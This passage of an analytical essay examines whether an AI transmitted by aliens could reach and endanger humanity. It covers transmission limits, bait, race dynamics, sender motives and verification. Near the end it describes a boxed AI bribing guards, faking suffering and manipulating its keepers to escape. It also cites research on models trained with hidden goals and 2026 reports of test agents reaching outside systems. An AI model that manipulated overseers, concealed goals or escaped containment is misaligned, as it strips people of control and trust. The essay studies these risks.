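| Human mind, on Carrigan's estimate | 1 gigabyte | 2.5 years | 22 hours |
| Model with a trillion parameters | 1,000 gigabytes | 2,500 years | 2.5 years |

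The lessons would take very little time to send, and a seed AI of a gigabyte or less would be practical even at Turchin's slow rate. A finished model would be impractical at that rate, because the receivers would have to record for 2,500 years. The sender could transmit it in one year at about 250 kilobits a second, two and a half times the rate Carrigan assumed.

Distance makes this harder because the power a dish receives falls with the square of the distance, and for a weak signal the data rate falls about as fast. Leech pictures Carrigan's link as a pair of dishes the size of the one at Arecibo, which was 305 metres across, and relies on earlier work about senders within a few dozen light-years. Suppose the link manages 100 kilobits a second from 30 light-years away. From 1,600 light-years, which Turchin considers too close for a SETI-attack, the same equipment would manage about 35 bits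 a second. A gigabyte would then take about seven years, and the trillion-parameter model about 7,000. A sender with the resources of a whole solar system could build a far more powerful transmitter, but that would no longer be the cheap link in Carrigan's argument, whose low costs apply to nearby senders.

Turchin suggests that senders in other galaxies could enclose a billion stars in artificial shells and use them as the dots of a picture, which he thinks could convey about 1 gigabyte. But if each star is either visible or hidden, it carries one bit, so the picture would hold only an eighth of a gigabyte. The receivers would also need telescopes that could pick out individual stars in a remote galaxy.

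Carrigan considered sending an object instead of a radio signal. He estimated that a ball of DNA 5 millimetres across could store about 25 billion gigabytes, and that sending it at a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light would take about as much energy per bit as radio. At that speed, the ball would take 100,000 years to travel each light-year.

### Would errors break the program?

Reddick could read her message despite the gaps, but a single wrong bit can stop a program or change what it does. If the receivers misread one bit in a million, a gigabyte would contain about 8,000 errors. If the sender transmits everything three times and the receivers take the majority value for each bit, an error survives only where at least two copies are wrong in the same place. As long as the errors are independent, the expected number drops to about 0.02, so the whole gigabyte would very probably arrive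 intact, though sending it would take three times as long.

Engineers have more efficient methods. McConnell recommends something like the Reed–Solomon codes used in storage discs and spacecraft communication, which add check data that lets a receiver repair even long gaps. He also wants the sender to divide the message into segments, because a telescope loses sight of the source as the Earth turns and will collect the pieces out of order. Data encoded this way looks like noise, so the sender would have to begin with plain, repetitive lessons that include the decoding program. This makes the message longer and gives the receivers another step to get right, but it doesn't look like a fatal problem.

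### Does a small seed exist, and what would it need to run?

The hardest objection to answer is that a small seed AI may be impossible. Nobody has built one, so nobody knows how small it could be. The best evidence that a small one is possible is the human genome, which by Carrigan's estimate needs only 0.05 gigabytes to specify a body with a brain that can learn almost anything. But a genome works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it, and the brain then needs years of experience. A seed AI would likewise depend on things outside the message. The computer blueprint could supply the machinery, but the AI would have to learn on Earth, using Earth's data and processors.

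AI developers face the same trade-off between size and computing power. The program that trains a large model is tiny compared with the finished model, but most of the expense is in the computing needed for training. A sender could therefore save a great deal of transmission time by sending only the training program, but the receivers would then have to train the model themselves instead of just running it. Running a finished model could still be demanding, because the parameters of the trillion-parameter model would take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. That is much more than a laptop has, though a data centre could hold them easily.

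Running the program would take even more computing power if it were designed for hardware very unlike Earth's, because that hardware would have to be emulated. Carrigan wondered what people would make of data that only a quantum computer could decipher. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one in principle, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A careful sender would choose a simpler design, but would still have to guess how much computing power the receivers had. If the guess was too high, nobody could run the program, and if it was too low, the AI might be too weak to do what the sender wanted.

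McConnell suggests that a civilisation with far longer experience of computing may have found AI designs more efficient than any on Earth. This would remove much of the difficulty, but nobody can check whether it is true. A program that needed a data centre would still be dangerous if a government or a large company chose to run it. Turchin claims that somebody would start the program out of mere curiosity, but for that it would have to be cheap enough for a private person to run, as well as small enough to send.

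## Why would anyone build it?

A sender many light-years away can't force anyone to run its program, and a program that needed a data centre would be expensive to run. The sender can include bait to try to give people a reason to run it. People might also have their own reasons, such as curiosity or fear that a rival will run it first.

### The four kinds of bait

Turchin describes four kinds of bait and calls each one a con. In one, an offer of aid, the senders admit that the program is an AI but present it as a gift that will solve humanity's medical and energy problems. They exploit people's need, and the offer would appeal most to those with little to lose, such as people dying of an incurable disease.

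The message could also offer each recipient power over all the others. This offer exploits distrust, and it becomes more persuasive as more people receive it. A government that doesn't want to dominate the world may still worry that a neighbour does, and Turchin expects the resulting race to override precautions.

The senders could instead warn of an enemy civilisation and invite humanity to join a "Galactic Alliance" for protection. Membership would require building an installation from plans in the message. This exploits fear and makes doing nothing look reckless. Nobody on Earth could disprove the warning, because the lack of any sign of an enemy could mean that it had not arrived yet.

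The last kind of bait is access to a galactic network with vast databases. To connect, people must build a more powerful receiver that includes computers. Scientists are the obvious targets because the bait exploits their wish to know more and makes the alien computer look like one more part of a telescope.

Turchin also imagines a message that looks like private correspondence between two other civilisations. People who thought they had overheard it would have less reason to suspect a trick, since nobody would seem to be asking them for anything.

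### What a promise is worth as evidence

Turchin accepts that any of these claims could be true, and that generous aliens might offer humanity a gift. But a promise doesn't help the receivers find out, because a dishonest sender can add one to the message as easily as an honest sender can. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Suppose that before reading the message the receivers think an honest sender and a dishonest one are equally likely, and that 90% of each kind would promise to cure diseases. After reading the promise, they should still think the two are equally likely, because a promise is evidence of honesty only if honest senders are more likely to make it.

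The request to run the program might even be evidence that the senders are dishonest. If 30% of honest senders and 90% of dishonest ones would ask strangers to run a program they can't understand, receivers who thought the sender was 50% likely to be honest should lower that to 25% after getting the request. Nobody knows the real percentages, and honest senders could be more likely to ask than dishonest ones.

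A sample that worked would be stronger evidence, but mostly of the sender's ability. Suppose the receivers start out thinking there is a 40% chance that the sender is honest and able, a 40% chance that it is dishonest and able, and a 20% chance that it is bluffing and can't do what it promises. Engineers then build a fusion reactor from a design in the message, and it works. That rules out the bluff, so the other two possibilities rise to 50% each. The receivers now have more reason both to expect a benefit from the program and to fear it. To learn about the sender's intentions, they would need a sample that a dishonest sender would be less willing or less able to give. It is hard to think of one, because the sender loses nothing by sharing a design, and a sender who badly wants the machine built has a strong reason to share designs.

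A cure for a human disease would be an odd sample for distant senders to include, since they would know nothing about human biology. If one turned up and worked, it would suggest that they had somehow been studying Earth. A distant sender would do better with mathematics or physics, which are the same everywhere. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without trusting the sender, but engineers usually have to build a design to be sure it works, and the test itself could be the trap. Turchin gives the example of senders who recommend quickly compressing 10 kilograms of plutonium as a new source of energy, which would have consequences for the whole planet. He considers this less likely than a self-copying message, because a civilisation that destroys itself can't pass the message on.

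Receivers who had a working reactor could also keep it without running the program. If the senders can provide finished designs that people can check, it is a little suspicious that they also want people to run a program nobody can check. An innocent explanation is that a program could adapt its help to needs the senders couldn't foresee. But a successful sample would probably win over many people who never thought about any of this, much as the missile interceptor wins over the government in *A for Andromeda*.

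### Would curiosity be enough?

Turchin's view that people would build the AI out of curiosity, even if the message offered no bait, is hard to assess. He doesn't measure how curious or careless people are, and nobody has tested the claim with a program that its users believed might be dangerous.

The nearest thing to a trial is *A Sign in Space*, a project that transmitted a simulated alien message and released it for the public to decode. Garrett reports that thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but took another year to decode the image inside it, a diagram of amino acid molecules. This is good evidence that a real message would attract a crowd, but because the participants knew that this one came from Earth, it is poor evidence that anyone would take a serious risk.

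The history of METI, the practice of sending messages to other stars, is more informative. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) describes a long dispute over whether anybody should transmit. Some opponents want a moratorium until the world agrees, and one calls transmission "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical". Transmissions are rare, but private groups have sent some, and no significant restrictions stop them. Turchin cites the same dispute as a reason not to rely on the SETI community to hold back. The people who transmit generally think that the danger is tiny or that aliens can already detect Earth, so they aren't knowingly risking everyone's lives.

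### How the number of groups matters

Suppose that n groups have the program, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of running it. The chance that they all leave it alone is 0.999^n, so the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.999^n. This is about 10% for 100 groups, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. With 1,000 groups, an average of only one runs the program, but the other 999 can't prevent that by leaving it alone.

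The figure of 0.1% is only an illustration. Real groups would differ, and the most reckless would add far more risk than typical ones. A single group with a 50% chance of running the program adds as much risk as 693 groups with a 0.1% chance each. The risk also grows over time, because a recorded message remains available. If each of 100 groups has a 0.1% chance of running the program every year, the chance that at least one has run it reaches 63% after ten years.

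To keep the chance that at least one of 1,000 groups builds the AI down to 5%, each group's chance of building it would have to be no more than about one in 19,500, and few human institutions are that reliable.

The value of n depends on who could run the program. If it worked on a laptop, n would be the number of people with a copy of the file. If it needed a large data centre, n would be limited to the governments and companies that own one, plus anyone who could rent or steal enough time on one.

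### The unilateralist's curse

This can happen even if none of the groups is reckless or selfish. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider cases in which several people want what is best for everyone, any one of them can act alone, and each has to estimate whether acting would do good or harm. Each estimate contains some error, so the estimates differ. The person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody, and that estimate is likely to be too optimistic.

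Suppose that running the program would do harm, and score its true value as −1. Each group estimates the value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and runs the program if its estimate is above zero. A single group would run it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group runs it is 58% with five groups and 97% with 20. The risk rises even if every group is equally careful and kind, because more groups means more chances for one of them to be badly wrong.

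The same reasoning applies to the decision to publish the message. If 20 people have a secret recording and one of them sincerely believes the world would be better off with it, the recording gets out, and the number of people who could build the AI may jump from 20 to thousands.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should be more reluctant to act than their own estimate implies. They could first pool what they know with the others, or go along with what everyone together would decide. A group that can't contact the others can still reason that its own enthusiasm is probably a mistake if hundreds of competent people have had the same program for years and left it alone. This restrains only people who accept the argument and care about the common good, not someone who wants the power that the bait promises. Turchin's main worry is that there will always be somebody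 like that.

### When the groups aren't independent

Real groups wouldn't decide independently. They would read the same translation of the message, listen to many of the same experts and perhaps obey the same laws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bait is convincing, in which case each group has a 1% chance of running the program, and that otherwise no group runs it. Each group's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one group runs the program can't exceed 10%, however many groups there are. If the groups decided independently, that chance would approach 100% as their number grew.

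| Groups | Chance that at least one runs it, if independent | Chance if all depend on the same bait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

The chance in the last column can't exceed 10%, however many groups there are, because nobody runs the program when the bait fails. So the fact that many people have the program doesn't make it certain that somebody will run it. That would require their reasons for holding back to be at least partly separate, so that an argument or a law that stops one group doesn't stop them all. Turchin tries to meet this requirement by appealing to curiosity, since people can be curious for many private reasons even when the bait is weak.

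Groups can also raise the risk by influencing each other. A group that expects others to run the program may decide it gains nothing by waiting. If that belief raised each group's chance of running it from 0.1% to 1%, the risk that at least one of 100 groups would run it would be 63%, the same as for 1,000 independent groups at 0.1%.

### Would states compete for the message?

Turchin gives an example of how such a race could begin. Country A has received a message from the Andromeda galaxy and is trying to decipher it. Other countries hurry to build radio telescopes and point them the same way, for fear of missing a strategic advantage. If the message offers unlimited power to whoever cooperates, country A can swear that it won't run the program and beg the others not to, but they can't know whether it is telling the truth. Turchin calls this a "winner takes all" game.

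The race makes sense only if the winner gets to control the AI. If the AI will turn on whoever starts it, a country gains nothing by starting it first, and its best response to a rival's project is to stop the project or show the rival why it is dangerous. So rivalry leads a country to build the AI only if its leaders think there is a fair chance it will obey them. Turchin expects them to think so, because he believes that people overestimate their ability to control AI.

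In a 2020 paper, *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence: A Realpolitik Consideration*, Kenneth Wisian, a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, and the anthropologist John Traphagan made the fullest case that detecting an alien signal could lead to rivalry between states. They worry about what governments would do to each other, not about alien AI or hostile aliens of any kind. They reason from realpolitik, the view that states pursue power and that law does little to restrain them when they think vital interests are at stake.

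*On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian, 2020) describes how an alien signal could lead to the first world war fought purely for control of knowledge. The signal might provide revolutionary science and technology, either as a one-way download or through a conversation, and a country that had this knowledge to itself might dominate the others. Unless the signal came from somewhere very close, most likely within the solar system, sending and receiving would take a large installation with specialised staff. Wisian supposes that there are about a dozen of these in the world, far fewer than the number of sites that the United States and its allies decided to put out of action in Iraq during the Gulf Wars. A superpower might therefore think it could keep its own access and destroy everyone else's.

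A reader of Wisian's post objected that the great powers put up with each other's spy satellites because destroying one would risk a war, and that they would leave each other's telescopes alone for the same reason. Other readers replied that governments have been foolish enough to start such wars before. Wisian and Traphagan don't claim the scenario is likely, but Wisian told Cooper (2022), in *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?*, that it is possible and that the stakes are high enough to take it seriously. He also said the facts about the signal are almost irrelevant, because governments will act on what they believe it contains.

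### The reply from Wright and colleagues

Penn State astronomer Jason Wright, philosopher Chelsea Haramia, and Gabriel Swiney, a lawyer who has worked on space policy, accept that a government might behave as Wisian and Traphagan fear, but they think a lasting monopoly is very unlikely.

Wright and colleagues' main technical argument is that receiving a known signal is much easier than finding an unknown one. A big radio telescope is expensive because it can point in almost any direction and listen at a huge range of frequencies. Once astronomers know a signal's position and frequency, a simple dish with one narrowband receiver may be enough. Many of the world's satellite dishes would do, and engineers could link several together for a weak signal. Wright and colleagues put the cost between tens of thousands and millions of US dollars, and they say a huge number of organisations could manage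 it.

Wisian replies that a faint signal would still require something like a major radio telescope, and that these are few, fixed in place and slow to build (Axe 2022, *Will First Contact With ET Spark a War Among Humans?*). A dish 100 metres across collects as much energy as 100 dishes that are each 10 metres across. Somebody with only one small dish could add together repeated copies of the message, but would need about 100 copies to match a single one from the large dish. If the message repeats once a year, as in Turchin's design, that would take a century. Linking 100 small dishes would be quicker, and although this is a serious project, it is well within the means of many countries. A faint signal could therefore give the owners of large telescopes a head start of perhaps a few years, but probably not a permanent monopoly.

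Wright and colleagues also doubt that the knowledge would be useful. They compare the receivers to medieval scholars with a textbook on nuclear weapons, who would lack the physics to understand it and the industry to apply it. If a country were close enough to a breakthrough for a hint to help, its rivals would be close too and would soon catch up. Better weapons wouldn't change much, because a country that had them would still face nuclear retaliation. A conversation would also be slow. A reply from the nearest star, about four light-years away, would take at least eight years, and most of the stars that SETI researchers examine are at least 200 light-years away.

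These points are much less reassuring when the message contains a program. The medieval scholars fail because they have to understand the textbook before they can use it, but people can run a program without understanding it. A program also doesn't need a conversation, since everything arrives in one transmission. Wright and colleagues list advanced AI, along with fusion, among the few cases in which information from aliens might give the recipients "profound and lasting advantages". They also allow that the delay would matter less if one exchange were enough to download a whole encyclopedia. Wright told Cooper that a monopoly wouldn't really be possible without a one-way message of that kind, and that there is no reason to think such a message is likely.

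Wright and colleagues count nine conditions that a detection must meet before Wisian and Traphagan's scenario can begin. A signal containing an alien blueprint would still have to meet four of them: it must be communicative, intelligible, rich in information and strong enough to carry that information. It would not have to come from one of the nearest stars, be too weak for ordinary dishes, or contain physics that humans could quickly master. Instead, a working AI would have to fit in the message, which is also a demanding condition.

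The two sides also disagree about what governments want. Wright and colleagues argue that states value prestige as well as power, and that a government that hid the discovery would give up the credit for perhaps the greatest scientific finding of the age. They note that states gave away vaccine technology and medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic to gain influence. Rivals including the United States and China also joined ITER, a shared fusion project whose treaty requires the partners to publish their results. These cases are evidence that states sometimes share valuable technology, but they don't settle the question for a program, because a government could announce the detection, take the credit, and still keep quiet about what its own analysts had found in the data.

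Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat who helped draft the first SETI protocol, told Cooper that Russia or China might not inform everyone else until they had extracted what was most useful to them. He thought Western intelligence agencies might stay silent too, because they wouldn't know what to do with the discovery and wouldn't want to reveal how good their equipment was. Wright pointed to a suspicious signal that seemed to come from the star Proxima Centauri. Its position and frequency reached the press before anyone had confirmed it, and it turned out to be interference from Earth. But the astronomers who found that signal work in the open, so the case is weak evidence of what an intelligence agency would do.

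Both sides agree that a false belief could be enough to start a contest. In The Planetary Society's *The Geopolitics of a Successful SETI Detection* (2022), the interviewer remarked that Wisian and Traphagan's scenario needs only the perception of an advantage, and Wright replied, "That's all it takes." In their paper, Wright and colleagues admit that SETI researchers have contributed to this perception, because they naturally emphasise the most exciting outcomes to the public and possible funders. The two sides disagree about the remedy. Wisian and Traphagan want guards and other security at radio telescopes. Wright and colleagues answer that if guards suddenly appeared, other countries would be convinced that somebody had found something. They would rather share the data and correct the misconceptions.

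It isn't obvious whether Wisian's view or that of Wright and colleagues implies a lower risk of somebody running an alien program. If Wisian is right and only a dozen organisations can receive the message, a 0.1% chance of each running it gives a chance of just over 1% that at least one does. But a dozen rivals who each expected the others to cheat would be unlikely to show such restraint, and at 10% each the total would be 72%. If Wright and colleagues are right, almost anyone can receive the signal, so nobody can monopolise it. That makes a war over telescopes less likely, but it also means that a very large number of people could run the program.

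### Companies as well as states

Garrett thinks both sides of this dispute have overlooked how people would compete for the content of an information-rich signal, which he calls a payload. Wright and colleagues show that a state would struggle to monopolise a channel of communication with aliens. But Garrett argues that many parties could receive the same payload, and each would want to be the first to decode and use it. They would have this incentive even if nobody could monopolise the channel.

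He also argues that the competitors would include large companies. Some already have most of what they would need: powerful computers, advanced AI, experts in signal processing and radio engineering, and in some cases networks of ground stations. A company that recovered even a fragment about energy, materials or computing might consider it extremely valuable. Nothing would oblige the company to tell anyone. The Declaration of Principles calls for openness, but companies are not parties to it.

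A company wouldn't have to discover the signal itself. Astronomers can confirm a detection only by telling other observatories where to look, and after the announcement anyone with adequate equipment can record the signal. Garrett expects that in most realistic cases the raw data, or the means to obtain them, will be widely available before anyone knows what they contain. By the time somebody recognised a program in the data, it might be too late to keep n small.

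This argument comes largely from Garrett so far, and it rests on what companies could do and what they would gain. His only direct evidence of commercial interest is from *A Sign in Space*, where the organisers took steps to prevent it even though the message was a simulation. His general point about incentives is still persuasive. Companies already compete to build advanced AI, as he notes, and some would see an alien AI as a way to get ahead. A company might also be more willing than a government to run the program early, because a competitor could beat it within months. But it would have to answer to owners, insurers and regulators if anything went wrong, provided they knew what it was doing.

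Garrett expects the competition to reward speed at the expense of rigour. A team that stopped to check its interpretation could lose to one that didn't, and a team that kept its methods secret would miss the outside scrutiny that catches mistakes. Fabricated translations and disinformation would also spread faster than careful analysis. Somebody could therefore run the program because of a promise that wasn't in the message.

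### What if AI does the decoding?

Most of these competitors would use AI to read the message. Garrett distinguishes recognising a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry symbols, from working out what the symbols mean. Machine-learning systems are already good at the first task, even with unfamiliar signals, but success at it does not guarantee success at the second.

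The systems have learned from human languages, mathematics and pictures, so they may find familiar things in data that contains none. Garrett warns that their output could be fluent and consistent but unfaithful to the signal. Such a mistake could do more damage than a failure to decode anything, because people might act on it. Even a genuine message may have more than one consistent interpretation. If it makes claims about nature, scientists can test the competing interpretations, but Garrett notes that this might take years.

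Mistranslation is a greater danger for the bait than for the program, because a promise of medical help comes with no worked examples that would expose a misreading. An AI system translating an obscure passage next to the program might turn it into an offer of cures, because human writing is full of such offers. People would then have a reason to run the program, based on an offer the senders never made. If most groups relied on the same few AI systems, they would probably all make the same mistake, and comparing their translations wouldn't reveal it.

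Garrett thinks AI might also make the message much easier to decode than people have assumed, and that this would make guidance more urgent, since quick, partial results would increase the pressure to act before anyone was sure of them. Easier decoding would also let groups without expert decoders reach the program, and each would then have to decide whether to run it.

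## Why might the machine be dangerous, and could it be checked first?

An alien program could harm the people who ran it for at least four reasons. Its sender might be hostile. The sender might have nothing against humans but transmit an AI that needs the materials humans depend on. The program might be copying itself from star to star with no one directing it any more. Or a well-meaning sender might transmit an AI that goes wrong through an error or a misunderstanding. Evidence that advanced aliens are peaceful would make a hostile sender less likely, but would do much less to rule out the other three.

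### What might the sender want?

Turchin lists seven purposes that a SETI-attack could serve, and says he does so only to show how varied the motives might be:

- The sender wants to study the universe, so the program builds research probes that report home.
- It wants no competitors, so it destroys all young civilisations without asking which of them might become a threat.
- It wants to get ahead of another advanced civilisation, and uses up young civilisations as a resource before the rival can.
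- It wants a base ready for spacecraft that are still on their way.
- It wants immortality, which its members achieve by transmitting their own minds.
- One faction is acting against another, as supporters and opponents of METI might on Earth.
- It has a purpose that humans would find illogical, such as making a work of art.

Preparing a base makes more sense than seeking immortality. If the sender's ships travel at half the speed of light, a ship from 1,000 light-years away takes 2,000 years to arrive and a signal takes 1,000, so an AI that people ran as soon as the signal came would have 1,000 years to prepare the base. For immortality, Turchin suggests that a few exabytes, or a few billion gigabytes, would hold an entire civilisation. At Carrigan's figure of 2.5 gigabytes of memory per person, one exabyte would hold 400 million people, but it would take about 2.5 million years to send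 at 100 kilobits a second. The sender would need a far better transmitter, and the AI would have to build a far better receiver before anybody could arrive.

Some writers doubt that many senders would be hostile. According to Cooper, Sagan believed that any species that survived long enough to spend large amounts of energy on signals must be peaceful. Alexander Panov, whose views Turchin discusses, expects most civilisations to grow less violent towards their own members and other life. Turchin replies that cooperation within a civilisation doesn't guarantee peace with others, just as a fox's cells cooperate perfectly with each other but the fox still kills mice. Turchin also argues that even if most civilisations are moral, a single exception is enough to harm Earth.

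Learned is also sceptical. He told Universe Today, in *If We Receive a Message From Aliens, Should We Delete it Without Reading it?*, that there is no compelling reason to assume benevolence, and asked whether any society had ever had a good experience of meeting a technologically advanced invader. All these views extrapolate from one species, and Learned compares the sender to invaders who came in person and wanted land or labour. The views show that nobody can rule out a hostile sender, but not how common such senders are.

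### Harm without an enemy

An AI could be dangerous to people without hating them. The AI in Turchin's scenario could use the atoms in their bodies and in the Earth to build its transmitter, probes, or a shell around the Sun that collects energy. It might also attack people first to stop them from interfering. Even a goal as innocent as studying the universe could lead to this, because a bigger telescope sees further and the AI could use the Earth's material to build one.

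The sender might itself be an AI that its makers failed to control. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* considers the case in which humans make this mistake. A misaligned superintelligence built on Earth would probably try to spread as fast as possible, and signals travel faster than ships, so it might transmit a copy of itself for others to run. If that could happen here, it could have happened elsewhere, and we could then infer little about what the message would do from the character of the AI's makers.

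A self-copying message needs a sender only once, so it can outlast everybody who had a reason to send it. Turchin points out that nobody asks why nature wanted to create viruses. In his example, a research program becomes "cancerous" by accident, and the errors that matter are those that lead to more broadcasting. For instance, a program that loses the instruction limiting it to one report leaves more copies than one that still has it.

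This example has two problems. The error correction needed for a gigabyte to arrive intact would also prevent most mutations, and a random change usually breaks a program. A seed AI is also supposed to keep its original goal, which makes accidental drift less likely. The message seems more likely to change because an AI deliberately rewrote it to suit its next audience than because of noise in the signal.

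Even a kind sender could transmit a harmful AI, because it couldn't test the AI on humans first. Suppose the sender designs a program to keep whoever receives it healthy and safe, based on what the sender's own species needs. Humans might care about privacy or the freedom to take risks, and the program could take both away while helping them. Turchin's example of harmful kindness is the Christian missionaries who destroyed traditional religions.

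Even help that worked perfectly could do harm. In the SETI Institute's *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, Seth Shostak imagines a physicist who has spent a career studying the structure of matter and then receives alien knowledge a thousand years ahead of anyone's work. The physicist loses their job and sense of purpose, and a society in the same position might lose much of its drive to make discoveries. This harm would be far milder than extinction, and Shostak doubts that aliens could make themselves understood well enough to cause it.

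### Wouldn't hostile aliens have simpler methods?

The best-known objection to a malicious message comes from characters in Sagan's *Contact*. According to Black Gate's *The Dream of the Numinous* (2021), delegates from many countries meet in Paris to discuss the machine the message describes. A Soviet delegate worries it might be a Trojan horse or a doomsday machine. An Indian delegate replies that the senders' technology must be so far ahead that humans could not threaten them. In Turchin's paraphrase, the characters conclude that aliens could find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth.

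Shostak makes a similar point for the SETI Institute. He finds it hard to think of anything humans could do for advanced aliens that the aliens couldn't do more easily themselves. He compares the idea to modern people threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war unless the Neanderthals wash their cars.

Hippke and Learned answer that sending a malicious message takes fewer resources than sending battleships. This is true of large ships. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, most of the energy humanity uses in a year. A transmitter running at one gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, would use around 3 × 10¹⁶ joules in a year, or about 1/14,000 as much.

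But the comparison depends on the size of the ship. A one-kilogram probe travelling at the same speed needs only 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, about a seventieth of what the transmitter uses in a year. If the sender could build a probe that small that would stop at its destination and copy itself there, attacking with it might take less energy than sending a message, and the attack wouldn't depend on the recipients choosing to run anything. However, a message travels ten times faster than this probe, and one broadcast can cover many stars.

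The objection that a sender would have simpler methods is strong if the sender can reach Earth, but much weaker if the sender is too far away to travel here and can't do anything on Earth without somebody's help. Shostak's comparison doesn't account for this difference, because the modern people in it are close enough to the Neanderthals to wash their own cars. The likelihood of a harmful message therefore depends partly on what distance is too far to travel.

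The objection also assumes that the sender has chosen Earth as a target. A self-copying message goes out to everybody, and its sender need not know that humans exist. The Indian delegate's argument rules out only self-defence as a motive. An AI that wants the Earth's material has a reason to take it even if humans are no threat.

### Could anyone inspect the program first?

According to Centauri Dreams, Carrigan advised people to understand the motives of a message before reading too much of it. He suggested that they might have to strap the chief astronomer to the receiving tower, as Odysseus was tied to the mast to hear the sirens. But the message may be the only evidence of its sender's motives, in which case people would have to learn what the program does by studying it.

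In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can check what programs will do. His theorem applies to any question about a program's behaviour, such as "Will this program ever send the message on?", if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written, such as how many instructions it contains.

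The proof relies on an earlier result by Turing, who showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, a program could use it to predict its own behaviour and then do the opposite. Similarly, if a perfect checker could tell whether any given program would send the message on, it could be used to find out whether any program P stops. A programmer could write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed and sends the message on if P stops. The checker's answer about the new program would then reveal whether P stops. Since no procedure can reveal that for every P, the perfect checker can't exist.

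Real computers have limited memory, so a checker could in principle follow a program through every state the computer can be in. This is hopeless in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't stop anybody from proving something about a particular program. For example, a program that contains no instruction that produces output can't send a message. Engineers have also proved much harder things. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its written specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and its designers wrote it with the proof in mind.

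An alien AI would be much harder to verify. The receivers would first have to state the property they wanted to prove, and nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as mathematics. The AI would also learn from data on Earth and perhaps rewrite itself, so a proof would have to cover everything it might become. And a dishonest sender could make the code hard to understand.

An honest sender could include a proof that the program has some useful property. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small program that the receivers wrote themselves could check each step. This could work well for something limited, such as a program that decompresses pictures. It would be much less useful for a seed AI, because the sender would also face the problem of defining harm, and for a species it had never met.

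The computer that runs the program would be easier to check than the program itself. A program inside a software imitation of the alien machine can only do what the imitation allows. If the imitation has no command for using a network, the program can't use one unless it finds a flaw in the imitation or in the real hardware underneath. If the receivers kept the imitation small enough to check thoroughly, they could be fairly confident about what the program was able to reach, even without knowing its goals. They would still have to read its answers, though, and those could influence them.

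### How well can people read the goals of AI systems built on Earth?

Researchers have some practice at working out the goals of AI systems that humans built. This is difficult because no line of code in a large language model specifies its goal. Its developers have to study its behavior or the patterns in its parameters to infer what it learned to pursue during training.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. This is good evidence that inspection can work, but people inspecting an alien AI would be in a worse position than the successful teams. They would have the program itself but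 no training data unless the sender included it, and nobody could tell whether the sender had left something out. They would also be looking for goals that no human had thought of.

Events in 2026 suggest that developers can't yet rely on inspection to predict what their own systems will do. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents under test had reached outside systems. These incidents show that isolation can fail even when developers know a system's hardware, training and purpose far better than anyone would know those of an alien program. The agents didn't necessarily have harmful goals, since an AI can overstep its limits while pursuing its assigned task.

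An alien AI might be easier to understand than a language model. If its makers wrote it by hand, its goal could be stated somewhere in the code. But nobody on Earth knows how to write an AI that way, so nobody can say how likely this is. A dishonest sender would also have a strong reason to choose a design that is harder to understand.

### Why a quarantined machine might not be enough

Hippke and Learned assume that nobody can tell in advance whether a complex message is safe, and ask whether people could examine one while containing the danger. Their paper is three pages long, so it is more of a sketch than a proof, despite the claim in its title that decontamination "is impossible".

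They begin with messages that don't need a computer, where any harm would come from the meaning. A short one might threaten to blow up the Sun and cause panic whether or not the threat was real. A longer text might demoralise people. A simple picture, such as the 1.9 million black and white dots in a puzzle the astronomer René Heller released in 2017, could be printed and studied on paper.

Unlike a simple message, a complex one would require a computer to read, because large diagrams and algorithms are impractical to examine by hand. Decompressing the message would already mean running alien code. Hippke and Learned point out that even a typeset equation can involve running code. Many scientists write their papers in TeX, a typesetting system that is also a full programming language, so a document in a similar format could contain a virus.

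A virus would not get in unnoticed through today's SETI receivers. Shostak notes that they average signals over seconds or minutes, which would destroy any content. To recover a program, astronomers would have to observe the source again with different equipment, which would give them some time to think about what they were doing.

Carrigan suggested analysing the message on isolated machines. Hippke and Learned take this to an extreme in a thought experiment where a message offers a "galactic library" in the form of an AI that will learn the receivers' language and answer questions. A small group inside a government keeps the message secret and runs the AI on a computer in a box on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. A Chinese delegate in *Contact* similarly proposes building Sagan's machine somewhere like the Moon if people are afraid of it.

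The lunar prison is vulnerable because people have to talk to the AI; otherwise the experiment would have no benefit. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for a 10% increase in its computing power. That trade seems reasonable, but once the keepers have accepted it, it is hard to say where to stop. The cure might be a design for tiny robots that nobody understands. The AI might privately offer the cure to a guard whose daughter is dying. It might also claim that a small fault in its box is causing it terrible pain, leaving the keepers to wonder whether holding it is ethical.

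Somebody might also leak the secret, and a movement might then form to free the AI for religious or philosophical reasons. Hippke and Learned doubt that a democratic government could resist a majority of its people, and they expect dictatorships to fall sooner or later, so they conclude that the AI would eventually get out. But a majority could just as easily demand that the government use the fusion bombs, which are there to destroy the AI.

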